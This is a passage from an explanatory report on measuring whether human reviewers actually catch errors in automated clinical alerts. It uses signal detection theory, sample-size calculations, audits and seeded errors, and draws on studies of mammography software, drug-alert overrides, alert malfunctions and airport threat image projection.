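A survey would cost much less than this test, but reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to their decisions. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation of it. Their accuracy was 37.0%, 49.8% and 48.8% respectively. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale without improving their accuracy.

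A higher trust score can't show whether review has improved, because trust can reduce one kind of mistake while increasing another. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 written cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. After each case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When the AI contradicted them and was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis in 26% of cases if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. When it contradicted them and was right, they rejected its diagnosis in 68% of cases if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The experimenters didn't control trust directly, so other factors may explain part of these gaps.

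Faster review is also ambiguous. Reviewers may be faster because a flag directed them straight to the doubtful baseline, or because they stopped checking alerts without flags. The sleep scorer who finished in 5 minutes had looked only at the places the AI highlighted. The team should record review time because it affects staffing, but can interpret it only alongside the error counts.

### The kidney alerts with cues

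Suppose the hospital runs the test and the results, scaled up to the 1,000 invented alerts, look like this:

| | Without cues | With cues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts corrected, of 400 | 200 | 280 |
| Wrong alerts confirmed (wrongful acceptances) | 200 | 120 |
| Right alerts confirmed, of 600 | 570 | 540 |
| Right alerts rejected (wrongful corrections) | 30 | 60 |
| Right decisions, of 1,000 | 770 | 820 |

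Reviewers make 50 more correct decisions with the cues. Their confirmations become more reliable, with 18% of confirmed alerts wrong instead of 26%. But their rejections become less reliable, because the share of rejected alerts that are correct rises from 13% to 18%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The cues prevent 80 wrongful acceptances and cause 30 wrongful corrections, so they reduce total harm unless a wrongful correction is more than 80/30, or about 2.7, times as harmful as a wrongful acceptance. If an untreated kidney injury is three times as bad as a round of needless tests, the hospital is slightly better off without the cues. The team should agree on the relative harm of the two mistakes before it sees the results, so that the results don't influence its judgment.

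### Better judgement or greater readiness to correct

Reviewers could also catch more wrong alerts just by rejecting more alerts of every kind. Signal detection theory distinguishes this from a real improvement in judgement. It assumes that wrong alerts make a reviewer more suspicious on average than right ones, but with some overlap, and that the reviewer rejects any alert that raises suspicion above a personal threshold. Better evidence reduces the overlap, while a lower threshold catches more wrong alerts but also rejects more right ones.

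If H is the share of wrong alerts corrected and F the share of right alerts corrected, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. The first measure, d′, is the distance between the two groups and is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart. The second, c, is the position of the threshold, which is 0 midway between the groups and higher for people who are reluctant to correct.

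| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without cues | 50% | 5% | 0 | −1.64 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| With cues | 70% | 10% | 0.52 | −1.28 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

The last two columns use unrounded values. The ability to tell wrong alerts from right ones (d′) rises only slightly, while the threshold falls by more than half. If the threshold had fallen to 0.38 and d′ had stayed at 1.64, reviewers would have corrected about 269 wrong alerts and rejected about 69 right ones, giving 800 right decisions. Greater readiness to correct could therefore account on its own for 30 of the 50 extra right decisions, and a memo asking staff to be more sceptical might have produced those 30 for much less money.

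Real reviewers may have a much lower d′ than these invented ones. Berger and colleagues found that when AI advice contradicted people's own answer, people rejected it in 80% of cases if it was wrong and in 66% if it was right. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43, although they cover only cases in which people had already settled on a different answer.

The two measures can also reveal harm that a count of missed errors would not. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment by Kunar, Montana and Watson in which more than 600 people without medical training looked for cancer in mammograms. Most had help from software that was right in 33%, 66% or 83% of cases, and some of these people, chosen at random, were told its accuracy. Those who were told had a lower d′ and were more willing to answer "cancer". They missed as many cancers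 as the others, but raised more false alarms when the software was right in 33% or 66% of cases.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to human oversight in general. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) reports two online experiments that used the theory to measure how well people checked information extracted by an AI. Both the display's design and the information people received beforehand affected how well they found errors.

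The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for wrong and right alerts. To avoid this assumption, the team can ask reviewers how sure they are and compare their accuracy across all possible thresholds. The formulas also fail when a share is 0% or 100%. When a reviewer rejects none of 30 right alerts, a standard fix given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is to count half a rejection (0.5/30, or 1.7%). If many reviewers need the fix, the test is probably too short or too easy.

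### Flagged and unflagged errors

The overall figures still don't show what happens when no flag appears. Suppose 100 of the correct alerts also carry a flag, for example because the baseline is missing but the injury is real. The earlier time estimate left these alerts out. The team sorts the alerts in the group without cues by whether a flag would have appeared.

| Type of alert | Number | Corrected without cues | Corrected with cues |
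|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, flagged | 300 | 150 (50%) | 240 (80%) |
| Wrong, unflagged | 100 | 50 (50%) | 40 (40%) |
| Right, flagged | 100 | 5 (5%) | 40 (40%) |
| Right, unflagged | 500 | 25 (5%) | 20 (4%) |

Reviewers with cues catch many more flagged errors but 10 fewer unflagged ones. Unflagged errors make up half of their 120 wrongful acceptances, compared with a quarter for reviewers without cues, and a later check that relies on the same flags won't find them.

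The split also shows how far reviewers are simply following the flags. A program that rejected every flagged alert and confirmed the rest would make 800 right decisions, only 20 fewer than the reviewers. The reviewers' d′ falls from 1.64 to 1.09 among flagged alerts and to 1.50 among unflagged ones. Overall d′ still rises because the flag itself is informative, with 75% of flagged alerts wrong compared with 17% of unflagged ones. A busy reviewer therefore has good reason to check unflagged alerts less closely, as with those graded "likely".

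### Evidence from mammography

The best evidence for such a fall comes from breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and a cancer it fails to mark resembles an unflagged error. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, gave 20 British film readers 60 cases to read with the software's prompts. Thirty were cancers, chosen so that the software had missed 20 of them, leaving nine unmarked and marking the wrong place in eleven. The readers did so badly that the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without prompts, to check whether the cases were just very hard.

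| Correct decisions | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases marked | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases left unmarked | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers still found far fewer of the unmarked cancers with prompts (33%) than without (54%). Over all cases, the average rates give a d′ of roughly 1.33 with prompts and 1.55 without, and a threshold of 0.62 with prompts and 0.31 without. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from readers being more reluctant to call a patient back when they had prompts. This fits the researchers' suggestion that some readers saw the abnormality but took the missing prompt as reassurance.

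The comparison wasn't randomised, because the researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with prompts also found slightly fewer of the correctly marked cancers. That difference wasn't significant, but it may mean that they were generally more cautious. They also knew the software from an earlier trial in which it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them that this set was different. Five of the ten who later completed a questionnaire said the prompts had been more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting, although fewer cancers had a correct prompt.

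That earlier trial had 50 people read 180 cases both with and without prompts, and found no significant average effect. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed its data, grouping the readers by ability and the cancers by difficulty. With prompts, the 44 less able readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six ablest found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hardest (95% range 3.4 to 25.7). The analysis was exploratory and took its group boundaries from the same data, so the result for six people needs confirming. Still, a hospital could see no average effect from its flags while its best reviewers got worse at the hardest cases.

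An American study by Taplin and colleagues had a similar result. According to Patient Care Online, the same 19 radiologists read a set of mammograms with and without prompts, six months apart. They found 62% of the cancers with prompts and 63.2% without, but prompts helped them with visible masses that the software had marked and hindered them with those it hadn't.

The more recent experiments used people without medical training. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks on the image with a short message beside it. In each of four experiments, 36 to 39 students judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software recognised 20 of these. Participants missed more of the other 10, and they did worst when every image carried a message, so that a cancer the software had missed came with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". None of the four experiments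 included a group without the software, so they don't show how many of those cancers people would have found alone. But the results are a good reason not to print "no problems found" on every unflagged alert.

A missing flag could lead to errors in at least two ways. First, reviewers may search less. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Second, cues can change how people judge something they have already found. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the software had marked the wrong place, although the same laboratory did not always find this effect.

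Some results are more encouraging. Diagnostic Imaging reports a study in which readers correctly ignored most of about 600 wrong prompts, although the number of healthy patients called back would still have risen from 76 to 85 out of 234. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched the image before seeing the prompts missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw both at once, with no increase in false alarms. However, they missed more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly (11% against 6%).

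A breast-screening reader searches a whole image for something that may not be there, while the reviewer of a kidney alert has a few numbers to check. The fall in corrections of unflagged errors could therefore be smaller on a kidney screen, and measuring it requires a test that includes unflagged errors.

### How many reviewers the test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise in corrected errors from 50% to 70%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a rise that size if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of wrong alerts needed in each group is roughly

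n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / (difference)²

where p is the average of the two shares, here 0.6. This gives 2 × 7.85 × 0.24 / 0.04, or about 94.

The formula treats every decision as independent, which would be true only if each alert had its own reviewer. A careful reviewer is careful throughout, so 20 decisions by one person give less information than 20 decisions by 20 people. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation comes from differences between reviewers. If it is 0.1 and each reviewer sees 20 wrong alerts, the team must multiply 94 by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9. The result is 273 wrong alerts, or 14 reviewers, in each group.

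Cases can be related in the same way. Lonkar notes that bank statements from one account aren't necessarily independent observations, and the same is true of repeated alerts about one patient. The team should also use a large pool of alerts, because if everyone reviews the same 20 errors, the result may depend more on those errors than on the cues.

To keep the example's proportions, each reviewer would see 50 alerts, made up of 30 right ones and 20 wrong ones, five of them unflagged. At two minutes each, 28 reviewers would need about 47 hours. That is enough to detect the overall rise but not the two harms:

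| Change to detect | Alerts per group if independent | Alerts per reviewer | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts corrected, 50% to 70% | 94 | 20 | 14 |
| Right alerts rejected, 5% to 10% | 436 | 30 | 57 |
| Unflagged errors corrected, 50% to 40% | 389 | 5 | 109 |

With 14 reviewers in each group, the test would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the fall in unflagged corrections. The hospital would most likely find a significant benefit and "no significant harm", and launch the cues believing they were safe. Small studies can miss even large differences, as may have happened in the other puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which had 20 students per group.

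The team would need fewer reviewers if each one used both screens, with different alerts on each, because consistent differences between reviewers would cancel out. If the cues affect everyone about equally, roughly 70 reviewers in total could detect the fall in unflagged corrections, instead of 218, though each would review twice as many alerts. Reviewers who have seen the flags may keep checking baselines after the flags are gone, so half of them should start with the old screen to let the team check for this.

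A short pilot would also help, because 50% and 0.1 are guesses. The true starting rate could be well below 50%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

Many hospitals can't spare 70 reviewers, and the law may not require a test like this. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect checks under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act to fall between simple checklists and experiments with real overseers. They acknowledge that experiments need expert staff and that results may not carry over to other settings. As one solution, they suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the answers aren't clear enough.

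The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". A checklist can't establish that impact, because the kidney screen would pass an item such as "the screen flags missing inputs" whether reviewers caught 50 of the unflagged errors or 40. Hospitals that use the same alert software could instead pool their reviewers and run one larger test.

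## Checking the cues once the system is in use

A test before launch covers one version of the rule and one group of reviewers. Later, a software upgrade can break a flag, or a flag that was rare in the test can start to appear on most alerts in the queue. To notice such changes, a hospital has to log its reviews and regularly compare some decisions with an independent judgement.

### What to record for each review

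| Item | What the software stores |
|---|---|
| Cues shown | Each flag with its wording, and the version of the rule that ran |
| Records opened | The results and letters the reviewer viewed before answering |
| Time | Seconds from opening the alert to answering |
| Choice | Confirm, correct or refer |
| Reason | The reason picked from the list, and any comment |
| Later outcome | Repeat creatinine, the final diagnosis, any dialysis record found later |
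| Origin of the case | Ordinary alert, audit case or seeded error |

Some of these items are weak evidence on their own. Opening a blood result doesn't prove that anyone read it, and a nine-minute review may include a phone call. Reasons are more useful if the log shows whether the promised action followed. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, the most common reason for an override was "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%). If a kidney reviewer answers "repeat creatinine", the software can check two days later whether anyone took the blood.

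The later outcome partly depends on the reviewer's choice. When a reviewer rejects an alert, the patient may get no further tests, so the record may not show that the rejection was wrong.

### Three measures for each flag

For each flag, the team can work out how often it appears, how often the assessment is wrong when it appears, and how often reviewers correct those wrong assessments. The last two rates need to be compared with the same rates for alerts without the flag. An alert can carry several flags. In an invented month with 1,000 alerts, the assessment is wrong for 400, and reviewers correct 340 of these.

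| Flag | Alerts with it | Wrong with / without it | Corrected with / without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline missing | 160 (16%) | 75% / 33% | 65% / 28% |
| Letter mentions dialysis | 50 (5%) | 90% / 37% | 84% / 31% |
| A result is over 24 hours old | 700 (70%) | 40% / 40% | 34% / 34% |

The third flag no longer helps reviewers identify wrong alerts, because alerts with it are wrong exactly as often as alerts without it. Reviewers have apparently learned to ignore it, which is sensible, but they could start ignoring the two useful flags as well. The team could remove the third flag, or show it only when a newer result could plausibly change the assessment.

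The last column can also show that a flag is harmful. If reviewers corrected 60% of the alerts with an old result when only 40% were wrong, the flag would probably be leading them to correct alerts that were right.

### Why the correction rate means little alone

If reviewers correct 1% of alerts, the system may be excellent, or the reviewers may be accepting alerts without checking them. The log is consistent with both explanations, so the team needs an error rate measured independently of the reviewers' decisions.

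A high override rate is just as ambiguous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found 158 of 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate, a far larger share than the pharmacists' reviews at the teaching hospital suggested. The two studies used different standards, but they show that an override count reveals little about whether the overrides were justified.

A modest audit can supply the missing error rate. Suppose a kidney specialist judges 100 randomly chosen alerts that reviewers confirmed and 100 that they corrected, without seeing the reviewers' answers. The specialist finds that 18 of the confirmed alerts were wrong and 82 of the corrected ones were. Reviewers confirmed 660 alerts that month and corrected 340, so the estimated number of wrong alerts is

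0.18 × 660 + 0.82 × 340 ≈ 398

This estimate, from only 200 judgements, is close to the true 400. The estimate for each kind of mistake is much rougher. With 18 errors in 100, the 95% range for wrongful acceptances is about 70 to 170 of the 660, so the team should combine several months of results before deciding that review has got worse. Alerts that reviewers referred would need a separate sample.

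Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes indicators for human oversight of AI in software security. They include the override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate, the share of seeded faults that reviewers catch over time, the share they catch when working unaided, and the median review time compared with the time available. Ghanem reports no new experiment, but most of the indicators would transfer easily to alert review.

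The first indicator needs careful interpretation, because a reviewer who has never overridden the system may not have met an error yet. If 0.5% of assessments are wrong, a reviewer who has seen 50 of them has a 78% chance of having met no errors. Ghanem's argument that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing is therefore weak when the reviewer has seen few assessments. An override rate that matches the error rate doesn't prove good review either. A reviewer who rejected 400 of the 1,000 kidney alerts at random would match the 40% error rate, but would catch only about 160 errors and discard about 240 correct warnings.

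### What reviewers' comments reveal

Reviewers often know that a rule is faulty before its maintainers do. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) studied the free-text comments that staff at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, typed when overriding alerts. The project began after a student happened to notice how frustrated some of these comments were.

Of the 282 rules that fired between May 2015 and March 2017, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments per rule and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. They classed a rule as broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its own stated logic, and as improvable if it ignored an important fact in the chart. They found 62 broken rules and 13 improvable ones, together 27% of all the rules that fired.

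Three of the faults closely resemble those in the kidney example:

| Alert | A comment | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Low or missing potassium in a patient on digoxin, a heart drug | "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" | The rule misread text in the potassium field, such as "hemolyzed" (a spoiled blood sample) |
| Heart patient without a beta blocker | "He is on beta blocker!" | The rule's drug list left out the class that contains carvedilol |
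| Blood test due for a patient on cyclosporine | "cyclosporine is eye drops!" | The rule had no exclusion for eye drops, which don't require the test |

Correcting the potassium rule cut its alerts from 977 a week to 474. Excluding eye drops did not significantly change the number of alerts, so a fault can draw annoyed comments even if it affects few patients.

The 27% is a minimum, since Aaron and colleagues didn't investigate rules with few comments. But one misfire was enough to class a rule as broken, so the figure doesn't mean that 27% of alerts were wrong.

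Counting comments was a poor way to find faulty rules. When the researchers ranked rules by the share of alerts that drew a comment, only 8 of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance. When they ranked rules by the share of comments with words or punctuation that suggested annoyance, 16 of the top 20 had a fault. A trained text classifier found 17, but it took far more work to set up. The hospital group decided to send all the comments to its maintenance team every day, with the annoyed ones highlighted. This is feasible because the comments average 25 characters.

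Marcilly and colleagues advise against free text when asking for override reasons, but these results complicate that advice. A short list is quicker to use and easier to count, but an answer of "other" would have hidden the eye drops. An optional comment box below the list would probably serve both purposes. The list can also reveal bad inputs. For example, one reason for overriding allergy alerts in the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* is that the allergy information in the patient's record is inaccurate.

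Not every hospital will get useful comments. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of the overrides and typed free text for fewer than 0.5%. Of the free-text entries, 68% were meaningless, such as "CCCC". Staff may comment more if they see that someone reads the comments and fixes the rules.

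### Faults that nobody reports

As with the varenicline nasal spray, nobody comments on an alert that fails to appear. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) covers four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Wright and colleagues used alert counts from before and after each fault to estimate how many alerts should have fired on each weekday and weekend day, then compared the estimates with the actual counts.

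| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099 but the rule still looked for 40 | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking status without values, so the rule could never be true | 176,708 alerts missing in 850 days |
| All reminders | A software upgrade made rules fire for the wrong patients | 859,182 extra alerts |
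| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients | After a restart, a drug database listed no drugs of this type | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days |

The same alert can fire many times for one patient, so the number of patients affected was much lower. Users quickly reported both faults that produced extra alerts, such as mammogram and cervical smear reminders for a healthy two-month-old boy. Nobody noticed the missing thyroid alerts for more than three years, until one of the researchers tried to demonstrate the alert and it didn't fire.

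A chart of daily alert counts would have revealed the lead fault, because the alerts stopped abruptly. It might not have revealed the thyroid fault, because that count fell slowly. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code and still triggered the alert, and new patients wouldn't have triggered it until they had taken the drug for a year. Aaron and colleagues point out that charts also can't detect a rule that has been wrong since its first day, because its count never changes.

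Test patients cover some of these gaps. The PRECISE team found its false zeros by checking cases before launch, and a hospital can repeat such checks after every upgrade or change of codes. For the kidney screen, it would keep a fictional patient for each flag and exclusion, such as one with no baseline and one on dialysis, and confirm that each still produces the right display. This is especially important for flags, because if an upgrade silently disabled the "baseline missing" flag, reviewers would see no warning and might assume the baseline was fine.

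Other hospitals have had the same problem. In a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers said their organisation had experienced at least one such malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reports on how the alerts were performing. The respondents came from a mailing list and may have answered because they had had trouble. But Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later found similar patterns across organisations and record systems.

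### Seeded errors in airport screening

Audits and comments depend on errors that happen to occur. Airports also test screeners, the officers who inspect X-ray images of bags, with fictional threats, because real bombs are too rare to measure how often screeners miss them. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. The software records whether the screener found or missed each projected item.

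The result is a hit rate for each screener. Under EU rules, screeners below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to the job.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. Reliability is the share of the differences in hit rate that reflects real differences between people and not luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

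kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Reaching 0.9 would take about 3.9 times as many, or roughly 360. By the last half-year, even 0.7 took 189 projections, because most screeners were finding nearly everything and their scores differed little. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the stored images.

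A screener's hit rate on projected items predicts performance with real objects. The airport ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items in their bags. Screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the item, which would raise the average 79% chance of detection to about 85%. However, hit rates were higher for projected items than for smuggled ones, so a screener who finds 90% of the projections probably finds fewer than 90% of real threats.

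Unrealistic images are one likely reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged 34% of them unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The figure was 65% for items projected onto loose things in a tray and 8% for items projected into bags.

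The data that Buser and colleagues used also lacked a usable false-alarm rate, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system has shown that it contains no projected threat.

### Seeding errors among kidney alerts

A hospital could add fictional patients to the review queue in much the same way. Their records would need blood results and letters that open normally, or reviewers would soon recognise them. The software would have to keep these patients out of the real patient record and reveal that they are fictional as soon as the reviewer answers, before anyone acts on them. At least half should carry no flag, because flagged errors mostly test whether people notice flags.

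Scoring individual reviewers would be difficult. If 2% of alerts contained seeded errors, one person would have to review 5,000 alerts to see 100 of them, which takes about 167 hours at two minutes per alert. A team that reviews 1,000 alerts a month would see 120 seeded errors in six months. If it caught 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 51% to 69%, which is narrow enough to detect a serious decline.

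The audit can show whether the seeded errors are realistic. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the same reviewer's miss rate on independently seeded errors. If the kidney reviewers miss 30% of the rule's own errors but only 15% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 2. Ghanem interprets a ratio above 1 as a sign that reviewer and machine tend to fail on the same cases. Seeded errors that are too easy to spot would also produce a ratio above 1, so the team should examine them before it blames the reviewers.

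### Ranking public-health data instead of setting thresholds

Few reports on deployed review systems measure whether the reviewers were right. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks up to five million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors at Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University. Threshold alerts had produced tens of thousands of warnings a day. The reviewers gave up on them and browsed the data by hand, often guided by what they had heard on the news.

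The new system scores each data point by how far it departs from what is expected and shows reviewers a ranked list with no threshold. Reviewers can start at the top and stop when the items no longer seem worth their time. The team later added filters, maps of where high scores cluster, and a display of how scores change as data providers revise their figures.

Reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute with the new system as they had when browsing by hand, which yielded one or two events per session. The 54-fold figure is not a comparison with people working through threshold alerts. Compared with a bare ranked list, the gain was about fivefold. The evaluation had only three reviewers, two of whom had helped design the system. It lasted three months, and the additions were introduced one after another, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

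Joshi and colleagues did not measure accuracy against an independent standard. They report that nobody later edited a recorded event, whereas reviewers had made at least three edits over a similar period with the bare list. They also re-examined the broader patterns reviewers had noted, such as repeated spikes of respiratory illness in Puerto Rico, and found that they corresponded to notable public-health events. Both results are encouraging, but an event can remain unedited because nobody looked at it again, and neither check measures how many events reviewers missed. Delphi could estimate that number by having someone inspect a random sample from the part of the list that reviewers never reach.

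Most of the gain seems to come from less searching. Reviewers generally spent longer on each row as the team added features, so they were probably not just clicking faster.

### Confirming defects in medical records

The second system searches patients' records for defects, such as a missing consent form for surgery. *Real-Time Medical Record Quality Control System (MRQCS)* (Zhu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at Peking University Third Hospital in Beijing. The system had 41 rules at its launch in 2021 and 597 by 2025. Reviewers confirm a defect with one click, which saves it to a database, or delete it as false. They can also add defects the software missed.

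From August 2023, the software suggested more than 97% of the defects recorded in the database. The share fell to between 84% and 87% after May 2025, when the hospital began blocking doctors from completing records with serious defects. These figures leave out every suggestion that reviewers deleted, so they don't measure what share of suggestions reviewers accepted or how often the software was wrong. A share of 97% could mean that the software found almost every defect, or that reviewers had nearly stopped looking for others.

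Zhu and colleagues found that all 734 defects reviewers added by hand in 2025 were of types that no rule covered, which makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Either the rules never missed a defect of a type they did cover, or reviewers no longer checked for such misses. Reviewers also found fewer complex defects, such as a muddled order of events in a patient's history, than they did before the software was introduced. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the rules, but reviewers who search on their own should still find what the rules miss.

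Reviewers became more consistent. Differences between them accounted for 78% of the variation in the number of defects per record in 2019–2020 and 32% in 2024–2025. Each period had six reviewers, but they were not all the same people, and they judged different records. Greater consistency also doesn't show that reviewers became more accurate, because six people who accepted every suggestion would differ only in the records they received.

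Zhu and colleagues say they didn't directly evaluate the accuracy of the software's findings because a full manual review would have cost too much. A random sample of a few hundred records, read by someone who hadn't seen the software's output, would have been much cheaper. After the launch, the hospital gave reviewers a mixture of random records and records that the software had scored as poor, but it didn't log which were which. Part of the rise in defects, from 21% of sampled records in 2021 to 59% in 2023, may therefore come from reviewers receiving worse records.
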